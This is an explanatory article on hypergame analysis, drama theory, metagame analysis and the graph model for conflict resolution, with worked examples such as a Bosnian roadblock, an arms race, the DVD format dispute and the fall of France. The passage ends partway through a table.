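# Hypergames, drama theory and confrontation analysis as problem-structuring tools

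## What hypergames, drama theory and confrontation analysis are for

Hypergame analysis, drama theory and confrontation analysis are methods for studying disputes in which the parties see the situation differently, or change it as they argue. They come from operational research, which builds models to help organisations make decisions. They grew out of game theory, the mathematics of situations where what each party gets depends on what the others choose. Analysts use them mostly to help people in a dispute think through who can do what, what each side wants, and which threats and promises nobody believes. Predicting how the dispute will end is at most one step, and an analysis can be useful without it.

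The first British troops in Bosnia had to clear roadblocks that rival factions had put up. *Confrontation Analysis* (1999), a book on peace operations by Howard, who founded much of this field, describes what a colonel might face there. He wants a roadblock gone and could use tanks to remove it. The militia could dismantle it, or could open fire if the tanks came. To go beyond Howard's example, suppose the militia believes the colonel's orders forbid him to use the tanks. The colonel thinks the militia must either take the roadblock down or lose it to a stronger force, so holding out makes no sense to him. The militia thinks he can only wait or turn back, so it sees no harm in holding out and thinks he looks foolish for making demands he can't enforce. Each side thinks the other is irrational, though both are acting sensibly on what they believe. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi,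 Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) treats this kind of misreading as central to the subject.

### The game that everyone is supposed to see

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the choices open to them and their preferences over the results. Terms vary in this field. Here a player is called a party, an option is a yes/no choice that one party controls (use the tanks or not, open fire or not), and a future is one complete combination of yes/no choices by all parties. Game theorists usually express preferences as numerical payoffs. Trencsenyi and colleagues explain that hypergame analysts instead use a preference ranking, which orders futures from best to worst without measuring how much better one is than another, because precise numbers for real-world results are hard to justify.

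The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police hold two suspects apart and offer each a deal for informing on the other. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis on software for hypergame analysis, also gives a version about an arms race. Two superpowers, North and South, can each arm moderately or heavily. They have the same balance of power whether both arm moderately or both arm heavily, but arming heavily costs much more. If only one arms heavily, it gains the upper hand. The table shows how each state ranks the four possible futures, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, with North's rank first.

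| | South arms moderately | South arms heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **North arms moderately** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **North arms heavily** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If South arms moderately, North does better by arming heavily (4 against 3). If South arms heavily, North also does better by arming heavily (2 against 1). The same holds for South, so both arm heavily and end at 2, 2, although both prefer 3, 3.

The future in which both arm heavily is a Nash equilibrium: no party can do better by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Write *r*ᵢ for the rank that party *i* gives a future, *a*ᵢ for its own choice and *a*₋ᵢ for everyone else's. A future *a*\* is then a Nash equilibrium if, for every party *i* and every other choice *a*ᵢ open to it,

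*r*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ\*, *a*₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *r*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ, *a*₋ᵢ\*).

None of the other three cells passes this test. Joint restraint fails because either state could move from 3 to 4 by arming alone.

The prisoner's dilemma is unusual because neither state has to predict what the other will do, since heavy arms are the better choice either way. In most games a party does have to predict its rival. For that, both sides' options and rankings of the outcomes must be common knowledge, which means that everybody knows them, everybody knows that everybody knows them, and so on without end. The colonel and the militia had no common knowledge even of the options.

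In the late 1960s the game theorist John Harsanyi proposed an answer to this, which was that a party unsure of its rivals' preferences or strategies should assign a probability to each possibility. According to Brumley, Peter Bennett, who invented hypergames, replied that real parties do not reason with such probabilities, so a model that assumes they do represents real conflicts poorly. This is a weak criticism of the mathematics, because a militia might consider tanks unlikely, and a probability can express that. The criticism is stronger when a party has never thought of an option, because it then has no probability for that option.

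### What each method gives up

Hypergame analysts drop the assumption that all parties see the same game. They write down a perceived game for each party, made up of the parties, options and preferences as that party believes them to be. The set of these perceived games is the hypergame. A party can be wrong about what others want, what others can do, or who is involved.

Suppose that both states in the arms race would actually be happiest with joint restraint, so that each ranks it 4 and arming alone 3, swapping the top two ranks in the table. Suppose also that each believes the other still has the ranks in the table. Each then expects the other to arm heavily whatever happens. Having only moderate forces against a heavily armed rival is the worst future for both, so both arm heavily. An outsider could not tell this race from the prisoner's dilemma, in which proof that the rival meant to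 hold back would only make arming more attractive. Here, though, such proof could end the race if both sides had it and knew that they both had it. Bennett and Dando (1982), in *The arms race as a hypergame*, offered several simple models of this kind, each reflecting different perceptions that might explain what the nations were doing.

Drama theorists drop a different assumption, that the game stays fixed. Howard (1994), in *Drama Theory and Its Relation to Game Theory. Part 2*, says the fundamental difference from game theory is that the parties can change the game through their dealings with each other, even when no new information reaches them from outside. In the prisoner's dilemma with the original ranks, suppose the two governments talk before they choose. Both will presumably propose joint restraint. That is their position, the future a party openly says it wants all parties to accept.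 But each would gain by breaking its word, and each knows this about the other, so neither can easily believe the other's promise.

Conventional analysis of the game stops there, but Howard is interested in what happens next, because the difficulty puts the parties under emotional pressure to see their situation afresh. They may think of new options, revise what they expect to follow from a choice, reconsider who is involved, or come to want different things. If each government comes to rank joint restraint above arming alone, the same two ranks change places as in the hypergame, and the promises become believable. The states then cannot gain by leaving joint restraint, either separately or together. The parties in the drama acquire these peaceful preferences by arguing, whereas in the hypergame they had them from the start but nobody recognised them.

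Howard accepts that people cannot simply decide to want something else, because real costs and settled values hold their preferences in place. He calls this resistance preference friction and argues that emotion supplies the energy to overcome it. Goodwill towards the person receiving a promise helps to make the promise credible, and anger can do the same for a threat. He rightly presents this as a hypothesis, because even if one can prove that the two governments have a reason to distrust each other, it takes evidence about people to show whether they respond by changing their preferences.

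Confrontation analysis turns drama theory into a working procedure. The analyst writes down each party's position and its fallback, which is what the party conveys it will do if the others refuse its position. The analyst then looks for dilemmas, which are difficulties of several precisely defined kinds. At the roadblock, the colonel's fallback is to send in the tanks and the militia's is to open fire. If the colonel knows that the militia doubts his threat, he has to make it believable, find another source of pressure, or change what he is asking for.

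### Structuring a problem before solving it

Operational research became known for solving problems that were already defined, such as how to schedule a factory or route a fleet of lorries. In *What's the Problem?*, an introduction to the newer methods, Jonathan Rosenhead objects that the traditional techniques are of little help to people who cannot yet say what their problem is. Problem structuring methods, commonly called "soft" operational research, help a group agree on what its problem is before anyone tries to solve it. The people with the problem usually build the model with an analyst, often during a meeting. *Problem structuring methods: new directions in a problematic world* says that framing the critical issues is typically the hardest part. *Hypergame Analysis* (2013), an entry in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, includes hypergames among these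 methods because they can represent how each party perceives the situation differently.

Rosenhead describes two possible products: a well-defined project that conventional techniques can then handle, and a view of the situation clear enough for the people responsible to agree on what to do. Neither is a forecast. Someone who took the colonel's picture for the true game would calculate that the militia gives way. If the militia does not believe that he may use the tanks, the calculation is wrong, and more careful arithmetic will not fix it because the mistake is in the inputs. A structured analysis would lead the colonel to ask whether the militia knows that he may use the tanks and what would convince it, which is more useful than asking whether it will give in. He might then ask his superiors to confirm his authority in public, for instance.

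The models are deliberately simple. Brumley reports Bennett and Chris Huxham's argument that drastic simplification is useful because it forces the modeller to decide explicitly what to include and how the parts connect. An analyst can add detail later.

*Conflict Transformation and Management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees* (2023) makes the long-standing complaint that most problem structuring methods are descriptive, and that people who have understood their problem still need to know what to do next. The complaint applies more to hypergames than to drama theory. A finished hypergame shows where the parties' views of the situation differ, but the client must still decide whether to correct the rival's view or exploit it. A dilemma in drama theory is more specific, since it identifies a particular threat, promise or demand that somebody has to make convincing or give up.

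### Where the methods came from

Howard published his first papers on metagames in 1966 and a book, *Paradoxes of Rationality*, in 1971. A metagame is the game that would exist if one party could choose after the others, knowing their choices. In the arms race, a South that chose second could adopt a rule, such as matching whatever North does. It has four such rules, because it can respond to each of North's two moves in two ways. If North could in turn react to South's rule, it would have 2⁴ = 16 rules of its own. One is to arm moderately if South's rule is to match, and heavily otherwise. If North follows that rule and South matches, both arm moderately. If South abandons matching, North arms heavily and South gets 2 at best. If North switches to arming heavily, South does the same and North gets 2. Neither gains by switching, so joint restraint is an equilibrium of the metagame, although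 it is not one of the original game.

Howard offered this as a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Harsanyi reviewed the book harshly, and the two argued in print through 1974. An obvious objection is that in the original game neither government sees the other's rule before choosing. The analysis of options, a practical technique that Howard developed alongside the theory, has lasted better. The analyst lists what each party can do and asks which combinations would hold. Howard's group at the University of Pennsylvania used it in studies for the US arms control agency in the late 1960s. The economist Thomas Schelling had hoped that game theory as a whole would turn towards applications. In a new preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) judged that hope mistaken but named Howard as one of a few notable exceptions.

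Bennett introduced the word "hypergame" in 1977. The early studies were of finished conflicts, such as the fall of France in 1940. *Shipping in crisis* (Bennett, Huxham and Dando, 1981) then reported a first attempt on a live problem, with some participation by one of the parties. The idea has since spread to computer science. Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies from fields such as cybersecurity and robotics, where the aim is often for software to reason about a deceived or mistaken opponent. This is a legitimate use of the same formalism, but it has little to do with helping a group agree on what its problem is.

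Drama theory dates from a manifesto that Howard, Bennett, Jim Bryant and Morris Bradley wrote in late 1991. In 1997 the British defence research agency commissioned Howard to study how confrontation analysis might serve peace operations. In the 1999 book that came out of that work, Howard proposes that a commander treat a peace operation as a linked sequence of confrontations, much as a conventional campaign is a sequence of battles, and aim to secure enough compliance for the troops to leave. He reports in the preface that later research in Bosnia found commanders already working this way without a vocabulary for it. They were borrowing concepts from artillery targeting to plan how to deal with, for example, a mayor and a police chief who refused to protect returning refugees.

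The last large change to drama theory came in 2007, shortly before Howard's death. In the first version, analysts found dilemmas by comparing preferences between whole futures. In the second, they look for declared intentions that the other parties doubt. The second version is simpler and usually yields fewer dilemmas, though some analysts still prefer the first. Most of Howard's writing, including the 1999 book, uses the first, so readers will find different lists of dilemmas with overlapping names in different texts.

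### Which method for which question

The methods combine easily. An analyst at the roadblock might begin with a hypergame, to find out that the militia has not considered the tanks, and move on to confrontation analysis once the two sides are talking and the doubt has been voiced. Often, though, a simpler tool will do. A hypergame is an ordinary game with extra notation when all parties see the same game. Drama theory has little to analyse if nobody can communicate or change anything before the choice.

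| Situation | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees on the options and rankings, and these will not change | What would rational parties choose? | Ordinary game theory |
| The options are known and the parties can respond to one another | Which futures would hold? | Metagame analysis, through the analysis of options |
| The parties may have different pictures of the dispute | What game does each think it is playing, and what could surprise it? | Hypergame analysis |
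| The parties are making demands, threats or promises | Which of these fail to convince, and what might the parties change? | Drama theory, applied as confrontation analysis |
| One party controls the result | Which choice suits it best? | None of these; ordinary decision analysis |
| All want the same future and trust each other to carry it out | Who does what, and when? | None of these; a plan |

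## Listing the parties, their options and the possible futures

Howard's analysis of options, the practical side of metagame analysis, sets out a dispute in a table. Gass and Harris (2001), in *Metagame analysis*, describe the aim as finding the threats and promises that keep a possible future stable. The analyst states the issue, lists the parties that can affect it and gives each a few yes/no options. The analyst then removes combinations that cannot happen, chooses the futures worth comparing, ranks them for each party and, finally, asks which would last. Hypergame analysts and drama theorists start from the same kind of table, so a mistake at this stage affects the rest of their analysis too.

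### Parties and options

The simplest example in Howard's *Confrontation Analysis* sets Allies against Rebels. The issue is whether the Rebels get what they demand, which Howard leaves unspecified so that the model fits many disputes. The Rebels' options are to give in and to retaliate, and the Allies' options are to concede and to crush the Rebels. Howard applies the model to Northern Ireland towards the end of the IRA's armed campaign, with the IRA as the Rebels and the British and Irish governments as the Allies. Giving in then means accepting negotiations in return for giving up weapons, and retaliating means carrying on with terrorism.

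A party belongs in the table if it controls something that bears on the issue. Each of its options should be an action that it can take by itself and that the others could check. "Reach an agreement" doesn't qualify because it takes two parties, so the analyst replaces it with the actions each of them would have to take.

Every extra option doubles the number of futures. Four options give 2⁴ = 16, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. In *Composite Consensus-Building Process*, Asa, Kato and Mine (2022) criticise the graph model, a later and more formal version of Howard's method, because the number of futures to be ranked is impractically large. They prefer a procedure in which people rank only the proposals under discussion. That procedure suits a group that has to choose one plan together, but it can't represent a dispute in which each side acts separately.

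Each added yes-or-no option doubles the number of possible futures, which is a good reason to keep the list short. Howard requires the table to include every option needed to describe what each party demands and threatens, and allows others that the parties have in mind. In his model of a UN commander facing an ethnic militia, he lists bombarding the militia's headquarters and resuming ethnic cleansing because both sides are thinking about them, although nobody is currently proposing or threatening either.

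The militia may also need to be split into two parties. Howard treats a party's aims as the result of arguments among its factions. The militia's leaders may want to let people move freely, as they have agreed to do, while the villagers who make up its local following do not. It is worth listing the villagers separately if they can keep a roadblock up whatever their leaders have signed, because they then control an option of their own. If they would obey, one row for the militia is enough. Splitting a party adds work, because a new party with two options quadruples the number of futures and needs its own ranking of them.

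Several linked tables can replace one enormous table. Howard gives a local battalion commander a separate table for a single roadblock, in which the demands follow from the senior commander's demands. In *Hierarchical Graph Models for Conflict Resolution*, Shawei He takes a similar approach to a central government in separate disputes with several provinces, and applies it to water diversions in China.

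### From sixteen combinations to a few columns

Howard shows three of the sixteen futures. Column R is the Rebels' position and column A is the Allies'. Column t is the threatened future, which results if both sides do what they say they will do when refused.

| | R | A | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rebels:** give in | no | yes | no |
| **Rebels:** retaliate | no | no | yes |
| **Allies:** concede | yes | no | no |
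| **Allies:** crush Rebels | no | no | yes |

Some of the other thirteen make no sense. An analyst might decide that the Rebels cannot both give in and retaliate, and that the Allies cannot both concede and crush. That leaves each side three policies (either of its options, or neither) and the table nine futures. If retaliating also requires an attack to retaliate against, two more futures are removed, leaving seven. But each of these rules is a claim about the world, and governments have sometimes made concessions while fighting. It is safer to remove only futures that are logically or physically impossible and keep those that merely seem unlikely.

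Seven futures are few enough to examine in full, but with more, the analyst has to choose which to keep. Howard advises keeping the future that everyone expected before the dispute, the one the parties are now heading for, each party's position, and the futures that parties might move to to force the others to act. He also keeps compromises, meaning futures that are no party's position but that two parties each prefer to the other's position. Howard used a computer program called CONAN in his consulting for governments and companies, but paper is enough for a table this size.

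Two futures are worth adding to Howard's three. In the standoff, s, nobody does anything. In the other, c, the Allies crush the Rebels, who do not retaliate.

### Ranking without numbers

Howard gives no rankings for this table, so suppose the two sides order the five futures as follows, with 5 for the best. (Howard himself numbers from the top, so that 1 is the best.)

| | R | A | s | c | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
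| **Rebels** | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| **Allies** | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

People find it hard to rank many futures directly, so one alternative is to ask what a party cares about, in order of importance. Suppose the Allies care most that the Rebels do not retaliate, then that they themselves do not concede, then that they do not have to crush anyone, and last that the Rebels give in. Every future without retaliation ranks above every future with it, which puts t at the bottom. Among the rest, R comes last because it is the only one in which the Allies concede. Of the remaining three, c ranks below A and s because it involves force, and A ranks above s because the Rebels give in. These four statements produce the whole ranking and would also rank futures that nobody has discussed yet.

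Under this rule, no amount of success on a lower item makes up for failure on a higher one, so it misstates the view of people who would accept a small concession to avoid a large battle. *Preference Elicitation in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that rankings are hard to obtain in practice. One of its remedies is the analytic hierarchy process, which turns pairwise judgements into numerical weights and so brings back some of the numbers that ranking was supposed to avoid. The thesis applies this process to a dispute over congestion at Canada's west coast ports.

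A complete ranking is often unnecessary. To test one future, the analyst only has to know which other futures a party prefers to it. Ille (2013) notes in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis* that these preferences do not have to be consistent with one another. The test still works if a party prefers the first future to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first.

### Testing whether a future would last

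The analyst tests a future for stability one party at a time, looking for unilateral improvements, which are changes in that party's own choices that it would prefer. For each improvement, the analyst asks whether the other parties could respond in a way that leaves the party no better off than when it started. Howard calls such a response a sanction. If there is a sanction for each improvement, the party has reason to stay where it is. A future is stable when this is true of every party.

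In the arms race between North and South, joint restraint gives each state a 3. North could arm heavily and move up to 4, but South would then arm heavily too, taking both states to 2. This would leave North worse off than before it moved, which deters it from arming heavily. The same reasoning applies to South. Joint restraint is therefore stable under this test, although it fails Nash's test, which doesn't take the other side's reply into account.

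The test rules out some futures. If North alone has armed heavily, South can move from 1 to 2 by doing the same. North's only possible response is to disarm, which would raise South to 4, so nothing deters South and that future is unstable. Howard also looks for improvements that several parties could make together. When both states have armed heavily, neither can gain by changing course on its own, but together they could move to 3, 3, and there is no third party to punish them.

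Critics call this reasoning the metagame fallacy, because two prisoners in separate cells cannot reply to each other. Ille answers that a prisoner may believe the two choices go together, because people who can put themselves in each other's shoes tend to reach the same decision. Let *p* be the probability that the other's choice matches one's own. Write *a* for the payoff when both cooperate, *b* for cooperating alone, *c* for defecting alone and *d* for both defecting. Cooperating is better if

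*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pd* + (1 − *p*)*c*, which means *p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*a* − *d* + *c* − *b*).

If the ranks 3, 1, 4 and 2 were real payoffs, *p* would have to exceed 3/4. Ille concedes that this is a demanding condition, and that each prisoner must also expect the other to reason the same way. He adds that unrepeated encounters are rare, which is the better defence. Two governments that can watch each other's arsenals for years can respond to what they see. For a choice made once, in secret, that cannot be undone, the analyst should use Nash's test.

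### The graph model for conflict resolution

Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel built on Howard's tests in the late 1970s. Marc Kilgour, Hipel and Liping Fang then developed the graph model for conflict resolution, whose first major publication appeared in 1987. Its users call a future a state and draw an arrow wherever one party can move the dispute from one state to another. Unlike an options table, the arrows show which moves can be reversed, such as making an offer, and which can't, such as a bombing. *The Graph Model for Conflicts as a Negotiation Support Tool* (Kilgour, Hipel and Fang, 1992) applies the model to the dispute over exports of Canadian softwood lumber.

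The graph model also distinguishes several meanings of "stable". *M*ᵢ(*x*) is the set of futures that party *i* can reach from *x* in one move, and *M*ᵢ⁺(*x*) is the set of those it prefers to *x*. *M*₋ᵢ(*y*) is the set of futures that the other parties can reach from *y* in one or more moves, with no party moving twice in a row. *M*₋ᵢ⁺(*y*) is the set they can reach if each move is also an improvement for the party making it. As before, *r*ᵢ is party *i*'s rank for a future. The four standard tests follow.

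- **Nash:** *M*ᵢ⁺(*x*) is empty, so the party has no improvement.
- **General metarationality (GMR):** for every *y* in *M*ᵢ⁺(*x*) there is some *z* in *M*₋ᵢ(*y*) with *r*ᵢ(*z*) ≤ *r*ᵢ(*x*). The others could punish every improvement.
- **Symmetric metarationality (SMR):** in addition, *r*ᵢ(*w*) ≤ *r*ᵢ(*x*) for every *w* in *M*ᵢ(*z*). The party cannot escape the punishment by moving again.
- **Sequential stability (SEQ):** as in GMR, but *z* must lie in *M*₋ᵢ⁺(*y*). The others would want to carry out the punishment.

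In *State Definition for Conflict Analysis with Four-valued Logic*, Yukiko Kato (2022) writes that the sequential test counts only credible countermoves. Joint restraint in the arms race passes this test because South would rather arm than stay at 1.

The Allies' position, A, is less secure. The Rebels have given in there, but they prefer the standoff and can get it by taking back their surrender. The Allies could then crush them, which the Rebels rank last, so A passes GMR. It also passes SMR, because a Rebel force under attack cannot stop the attack by itself. But A fails SEQ, because the Allies rank the standoff above using force and so would not want to crush the Rebels. If the Allies preferred crushing the Rebels to the standoff, A would pass all three. The Rebels can only guess at this preference, and a commander can see from the table that it is the one to discuss with his government.

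### Capability and intention

Two papers from 2026 extend the graph model to beliefs of this kind. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) considers announcements, military exercises and leaks, which change what others believe without changing anyone's options. The standard model treats them as having no effect. Kato records beliefs about whether a party can make a move separately from beliefs about whether it would want to. Evidence about what opponents can do may change the result under GMR, SMR or SEQ. Evidence about what they want can affect only SEQ, because the other tests don't take opponents' preferences into account.

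Kato's example is the negotiation over the DVD. In late 1994 Philips and Sony announced one disc, and Toshiba, Matsushita, Time Warner and others announced another that was incompatible with it. A working group of computer companies, in which IBM was prominent, wanted a single format, and both camps needed its support. The model has three parties and eight yes-or-no options, which give 256 combinations, of which 33 are feasible. Each camp would gain by launching its own disc first, unless the computer companies refused to support it or endorsed the rival.

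Under GMR, waiting is stable for both camps at every stage of the negotiation, because the computer companies could always have punished a launch. Under SEQ, the result changes from stage to stage. In May 1995 the computer companies publicly called for one format, and both camps had reason to expect punishment. By the summer the Toshiba camp seems to have believed that the computer companies favoured its disc and so would not punish a launch, which meant that waiting was no longer stable for that camp. In September IBM let both camps know that it would endorse a compromise, which restored the deterrent, and the camps reached a general agreement that month.

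The case is an illustration and cannot show why the companies settled. Kato reconstructed the rankings from published accounts, which disagree about who was told what that summer. But the verdicts rest on only a few comparisons, which Kato lists, so a sceptic can check those and ignore the rest of the 33-row ranking.

The same paper examines what happens when a third party leaves two rival powers unsure whose side it would take. If both powers treat conflicting evidence as a reason to believe the third party would oppose them, both are deterred, and the ambiguity can protect the status quo. If both dismiss the threat when the evidence conflicts, neither is deterred, and the ambiguity can undermine the status quo.

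In the other paper, *A Four-Valued Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026), Kato gives each option one of four statuses: yes, no, conflicting evidence or no evidence. Kato also proved the relations among the standard tests in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. Any future that passes Nash's test also passes SMR and SEQ, and any future that passes either of those passes GMR. The proof assumes nothing about preferences, so it holds even for a party that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Writing the theory in Lean also exposed a false assumption in Kato's own extension, which Kato then replaced. Several of the newer theorems, including one about keeping a conflict away from catastrophic futures, have so far been proved only on paper. The Lean work makes it unlikely that a surprising verdict comes from a flaw in how the standard tests fit together, but it doesn't make an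 analyst's rankings more accurate.

### Too many stable futures

Many futures pass the looser tests, because a party can threaten almost anything and GMR counts every possible punishment, even one that would hurt the punisher more than the offender. In the DVD model, GMR gave the same answer whatever the camps believed. A list of five futures that might all last is little help to someone who wants to know how a dispute will end.

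A partial answer is to use the stricter tests, or to look at how a dispute might reach each future. Ille takes the second approach with the prisoner's dilemma. If neither player begins with any idea what the other will do, three of the four starting points lead to mutual defection and one leads to cooperation, although both results are stable.

The better answer is that the tests help a decision-maker see what keeps a future in place. CIMI's *The Graph Model for Conflict Resolution*, an abstract for a talk in Toulouse, presents the method as a way to give a particular decision-maker useful insights. A finding such as "A holds only if the Rebels believe we would attack" is useful even if three other futures are also stable. Howard's rule for stability was stricter than GMR, since he required a credible sanction against every credible improvement. GMR is most informative when a future fails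 it, because some party can then leave that future and the others can do nothing to deter it. The objection does hold against analysts who present a list of stable futures as a forecast.

### How a bad table shows itself

The stability tests are also good for finding mistakes in the table. In column R the Allies concede, but they would prefer the standoff, so they have a reason to withdraw the concession. The rule adopted earlier lets the Rebels retaliate only if attacked, so they cannot punish the Allies for withdrawing it, and R fails even GMR. Stranger still, column t, the threatened future, comes out as a Nash equilibrium. It is the Allies' worst future, yet they cannot leave it, because the same rule removed every future in which they stop fighting while the Rebels carry on.

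Anyone who remembers Northern Ireland would object that the IRA could resume bombing if the governments broke a promise, and that the governments could cease fire first. The error comes from the rule that a party can retaliate only after an attack. Without that rule, the threat of renewed violence gives the Allies a reason to keep their concession, and they are free to stop fighting. When people who know the dispute find a result absurd, an option or a future is usually missing.

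Analysts can also wrongly exclude a future because it is terrible, even though a party's restraint depends on it. Kato's second paper describes two hostile nations that can each escalate. If both do, either could start a nuclear exchange. One of them would like to escalate alone but holds back because its rival would follow. If the analyst excludes nuclear war, and every future one step away from it, as too dangerous, mutual escalation disappears from the analysis. The rival can then no longer respond to escalation, so the first nation's restraint stops being stable.

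New options also appear during disputes. Howard's book includes a play about an imaginary peace operation, in which a general thinks of blaming the government, adding a row to the table. If the people in the room keep proposing actions that aren't in the table, the list was too short.

Another warning sign is a party whose preferences among the futures nobody can rank. The party may control nothing that matters, in which case the analyst can drop it. If it controls something important, the gap is serious, because the analyst knows what the party could do but not what it would do. The computer companies were in that position in the DVD dispute, and the outcome depended on them. Kato's model leaves out the Hollywood studios, although they had set requirements for the disc. An analyst advising one of the camps in 1995 would have had to ask whether the studios could make a format fail by themselves.

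The wording of an option can also hide a disagreement. The UN commander and the militia in Howard's example have signed an agreement, and both say they want it kept. If the table had a single option called "keep the agreement", they would appear to agree completely. Howard instead lists ending ethnic cleansing and allowing free movement as separate options. The militia has done the first but not the second, and the commander suspects it never will. Whenever two parties say yes to the same option, it helps to ask each of them what specific actions the other would have to take.

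## Writing down the game each party believes it is playing

An options table with one ranking per party assumes that everyone involved would recognise it as the dispute they are in. A hypergame has a separate table for each party. Trencsenyi and colleagues define it as

*H* = (*N*, {*G*ᵢ}), where *G*ᵢ = (*N*ᵢ, *A*ᵢ, *R*ᵢ) for each party *i* in *N*.

*N* is the set of parties actually involved. *G*ᵢ is party *i*'s perceived game, with the parties (*N*ᵢ), options (*A*ᵢ) and preference rankings (*R*ᵢ) as *i* believes them to be. Party *i* knows its own ranking but has to guess the others. The colonel at the roadblock, for example, must guess the militia's ranking to complete his table, and he may get it badly wrong.

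### What a party can get wrong

A party may be mistaken about who is playing. If the colonel doesn't know that villagers are keeping the roadblock up against their leaders' orders, his table has no row for them, and he concludes that the leaders are breaking their word.

Trencsenyi and colleagues call it underperception when a party's game omits something real, and overperception when it includes something that doesn't exist. A militia that wrongly thinks the colonel's orders forbid tanks has underperceived his options. If his orders did forbid them and the militia feared them anyway, it might take down the roadblock to escape a threat he could not carry out.

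In the arms race, both states would have most preferred joint restraint, but each wrongly believed the other wanted the upper hand. Such a mistake about preferences is harder to catch than a missing option. Once tanks are on the road, nobody doubts that the colonel can use them. But a state seeking the upper hand would also arm heavily, so each state's arming seems to confirm the other's wrong belief.

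### Beliefs about beliefs

Analysts grade hypergames by level. At level 0 everyone sees the same game and ordinary game theory applies. At level 1 the perceived games differ and nobody realises it. At level 2 at least one party realises it, so the analyst also writes down *G*ᵢⱼ, the game that *i* thinks *j* sees. At level 3 some party knows that another has noticed the difference, so the analyst adds *G*ᵢⱼₖ, the game that *i* thinks *j* attributes to *k*. Some papers, including *Hypergame Theory* (Kovach, Gibson and Lamont, 2015), write these subscripts in the opposite order.

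The number of tables grows quickly. With *p* parties, a level *n* analysis needs *p*ⁿ tables, so two parties need two tables at level 1 and eight at level 3, while three parties need 27 at level 3.

The Normandy landings of 1944 show what the third level is for. Brumley describes a model by Fraser and Hipel in which the Allies can land at Normandy or Calais and the Germans can defend one or the other. The Allies let the Germans learn that they were buying maps of the Calais region, and the Germans prepared to meet them there. It makes little sense to land where the defenders are waiting, but in the model the Germans believed that the Allies had made a feint at Normandy, thought it had succeeded, and so expected to find the defenders there and the way clear at Calais. The rest of the German picture depends on this belief about what the Allies believed about the Germans.

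Few disputes need a hypergame above level 3. Brumley reports Fraser and Hipel's view that higher levels are unnecessary, and Trencsenyi and colleagues also stop at level 3 because people seldom reason more deeply than that about one another.

### Solving each game and combining the choices

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Write down each party's perceived game.
2. Solve each game separately, as if it were the only one. Note what its owner would choose and what its owner expects the others to do.
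3. Take only the owner's choice from each game and put these choices together. The result is the predicted outcome.
4. Compare that outcome with what each party expected.

Two parties may describe the same action differently or split it into different options, so in the third step the analyst has to decide which entries in one table correspond to which entries in another.

To find what *i* will do at level 2, the analyst first solves the innermost game, the one *i* thinks *j* sees. This gives the choice *i* expects from *j*, and the analyst then finds *i*'s best reply to it in *i*'s own game. *Hierarchical Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2016) calls a choice reached this way subjectively rationalizable. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to score the private, unenforceable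 deals that players make in the board game Diplomacy. The score multiplies a deal's value to one player by that player's estimate of how likely the other is to keep it, so a deal that would be excellent if honoured can score badly.

An example from Sasaki and Kijima's *Preservation of Misperceptions* shows why the fourth step matters. A boy and a girl must choose separately between a boxing match and a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers the concert, but each would rather be with the other than alone. Suppose he thinks she has no interest in boxing, and she thinks he has no interest in music. He then goes to the concert to join her, and she goes to the boxing match to join him. Neither expected this, so both have a reason to find out what went wrong.

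Suppose instead that he thinks she would most like to watch boxing together, while she still thinks he has no interest in music. Both go to the boxing, as both expected. They are as mistaken about each other as before, but they can't learn this from what happened. They will do the same on the next date unless she looks bored or one of her friends says something.

Two definitions capture the difference. Let *a*\* be an outcome and *a*ᵢ\* party *i*'s choice in it.

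- **Weak hypergame equilibrium:** for every party *i*, *a*ᵢ\* is *i*'s part of some Nash equilibrium of *G*ᵢ.
- **Strong hypergame equilibrium:** for every party *i*, the whole outcome *a*\* is a Nash equilibrium of *G*ᵢ.

The first date is only a weak equilibrium, while the evening of boxing is a strong one. Every strong equilibrium is also weak. The terms "weak" and "strong" come from *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025). Sasaki and Kijima call the weak kind a hyper Nash equilibrium and the strong kind a stable hyper Nash equilibrium. The survey by Trencsenyi and colleagues uses "hypergame Nash equilibrium" for the strong kind, so readers have to check which kind an author means.

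In the arms race, heavy arming by both states is a strong equilibrium, which is why the mistake can last for years. Sasaki and Kijima also prove that when parties are wrong only about each other's preferences, any strong equilibrium would still be an equilibrium if all the mistakes disappeared. If the two states learned the truth, joint restraint would become an equilibrium too, but mutual heavy arming would remain one, and they would still have to move away from it together.

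Weak equilibria need more caution, because they can contain surprises that arise without misperception. If the boy and girl understood each other perfectly, their game would have two equilibria, one with both at the boxing and one with both at the concert. He might aim for one and she for the other, so all four combinations pass the weak test. An analyst who saw them end up apart could not infer that either had misread the other.

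### The fall of France

Bennett and Dando's 1979 study of the fall of France is the classic example of a hypergame. In May 1940 the French command expected a German attack either on the Maginot line, the fortifications facing Germany, or further north through Belgium. It thought the Ardennes, the wooded hills between the two, were too difficult for a major attack. Trencsenyi reconstructs the rankings of the outcomes. In the French game each side has two options. Each cell shows Germany's rank first, and higher numbers are better.

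| | France reinforces the Maginot line | France moves north |
|---|---|---|
| **Germany attacks the Maginot line** | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **Germany attacks in the north** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Whatever France does, Germany does better by attacking in the north (4 against 1, or 3 against 2). France can see this, and against a northern attack it does better by moving north (2 against 1). The only equilibrium has both armies in the north. The French plan covered every attack in the French game, and Brumley reports Bennett and Dando's conclusion that, from a game-theoretic viewpoint, nobody could fault it.

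The German game had an extra row and an extra column.

| | France reinforces the Maginot line | France moves north | France counter-attacks in the Ardennes |
|---|---|---|---|
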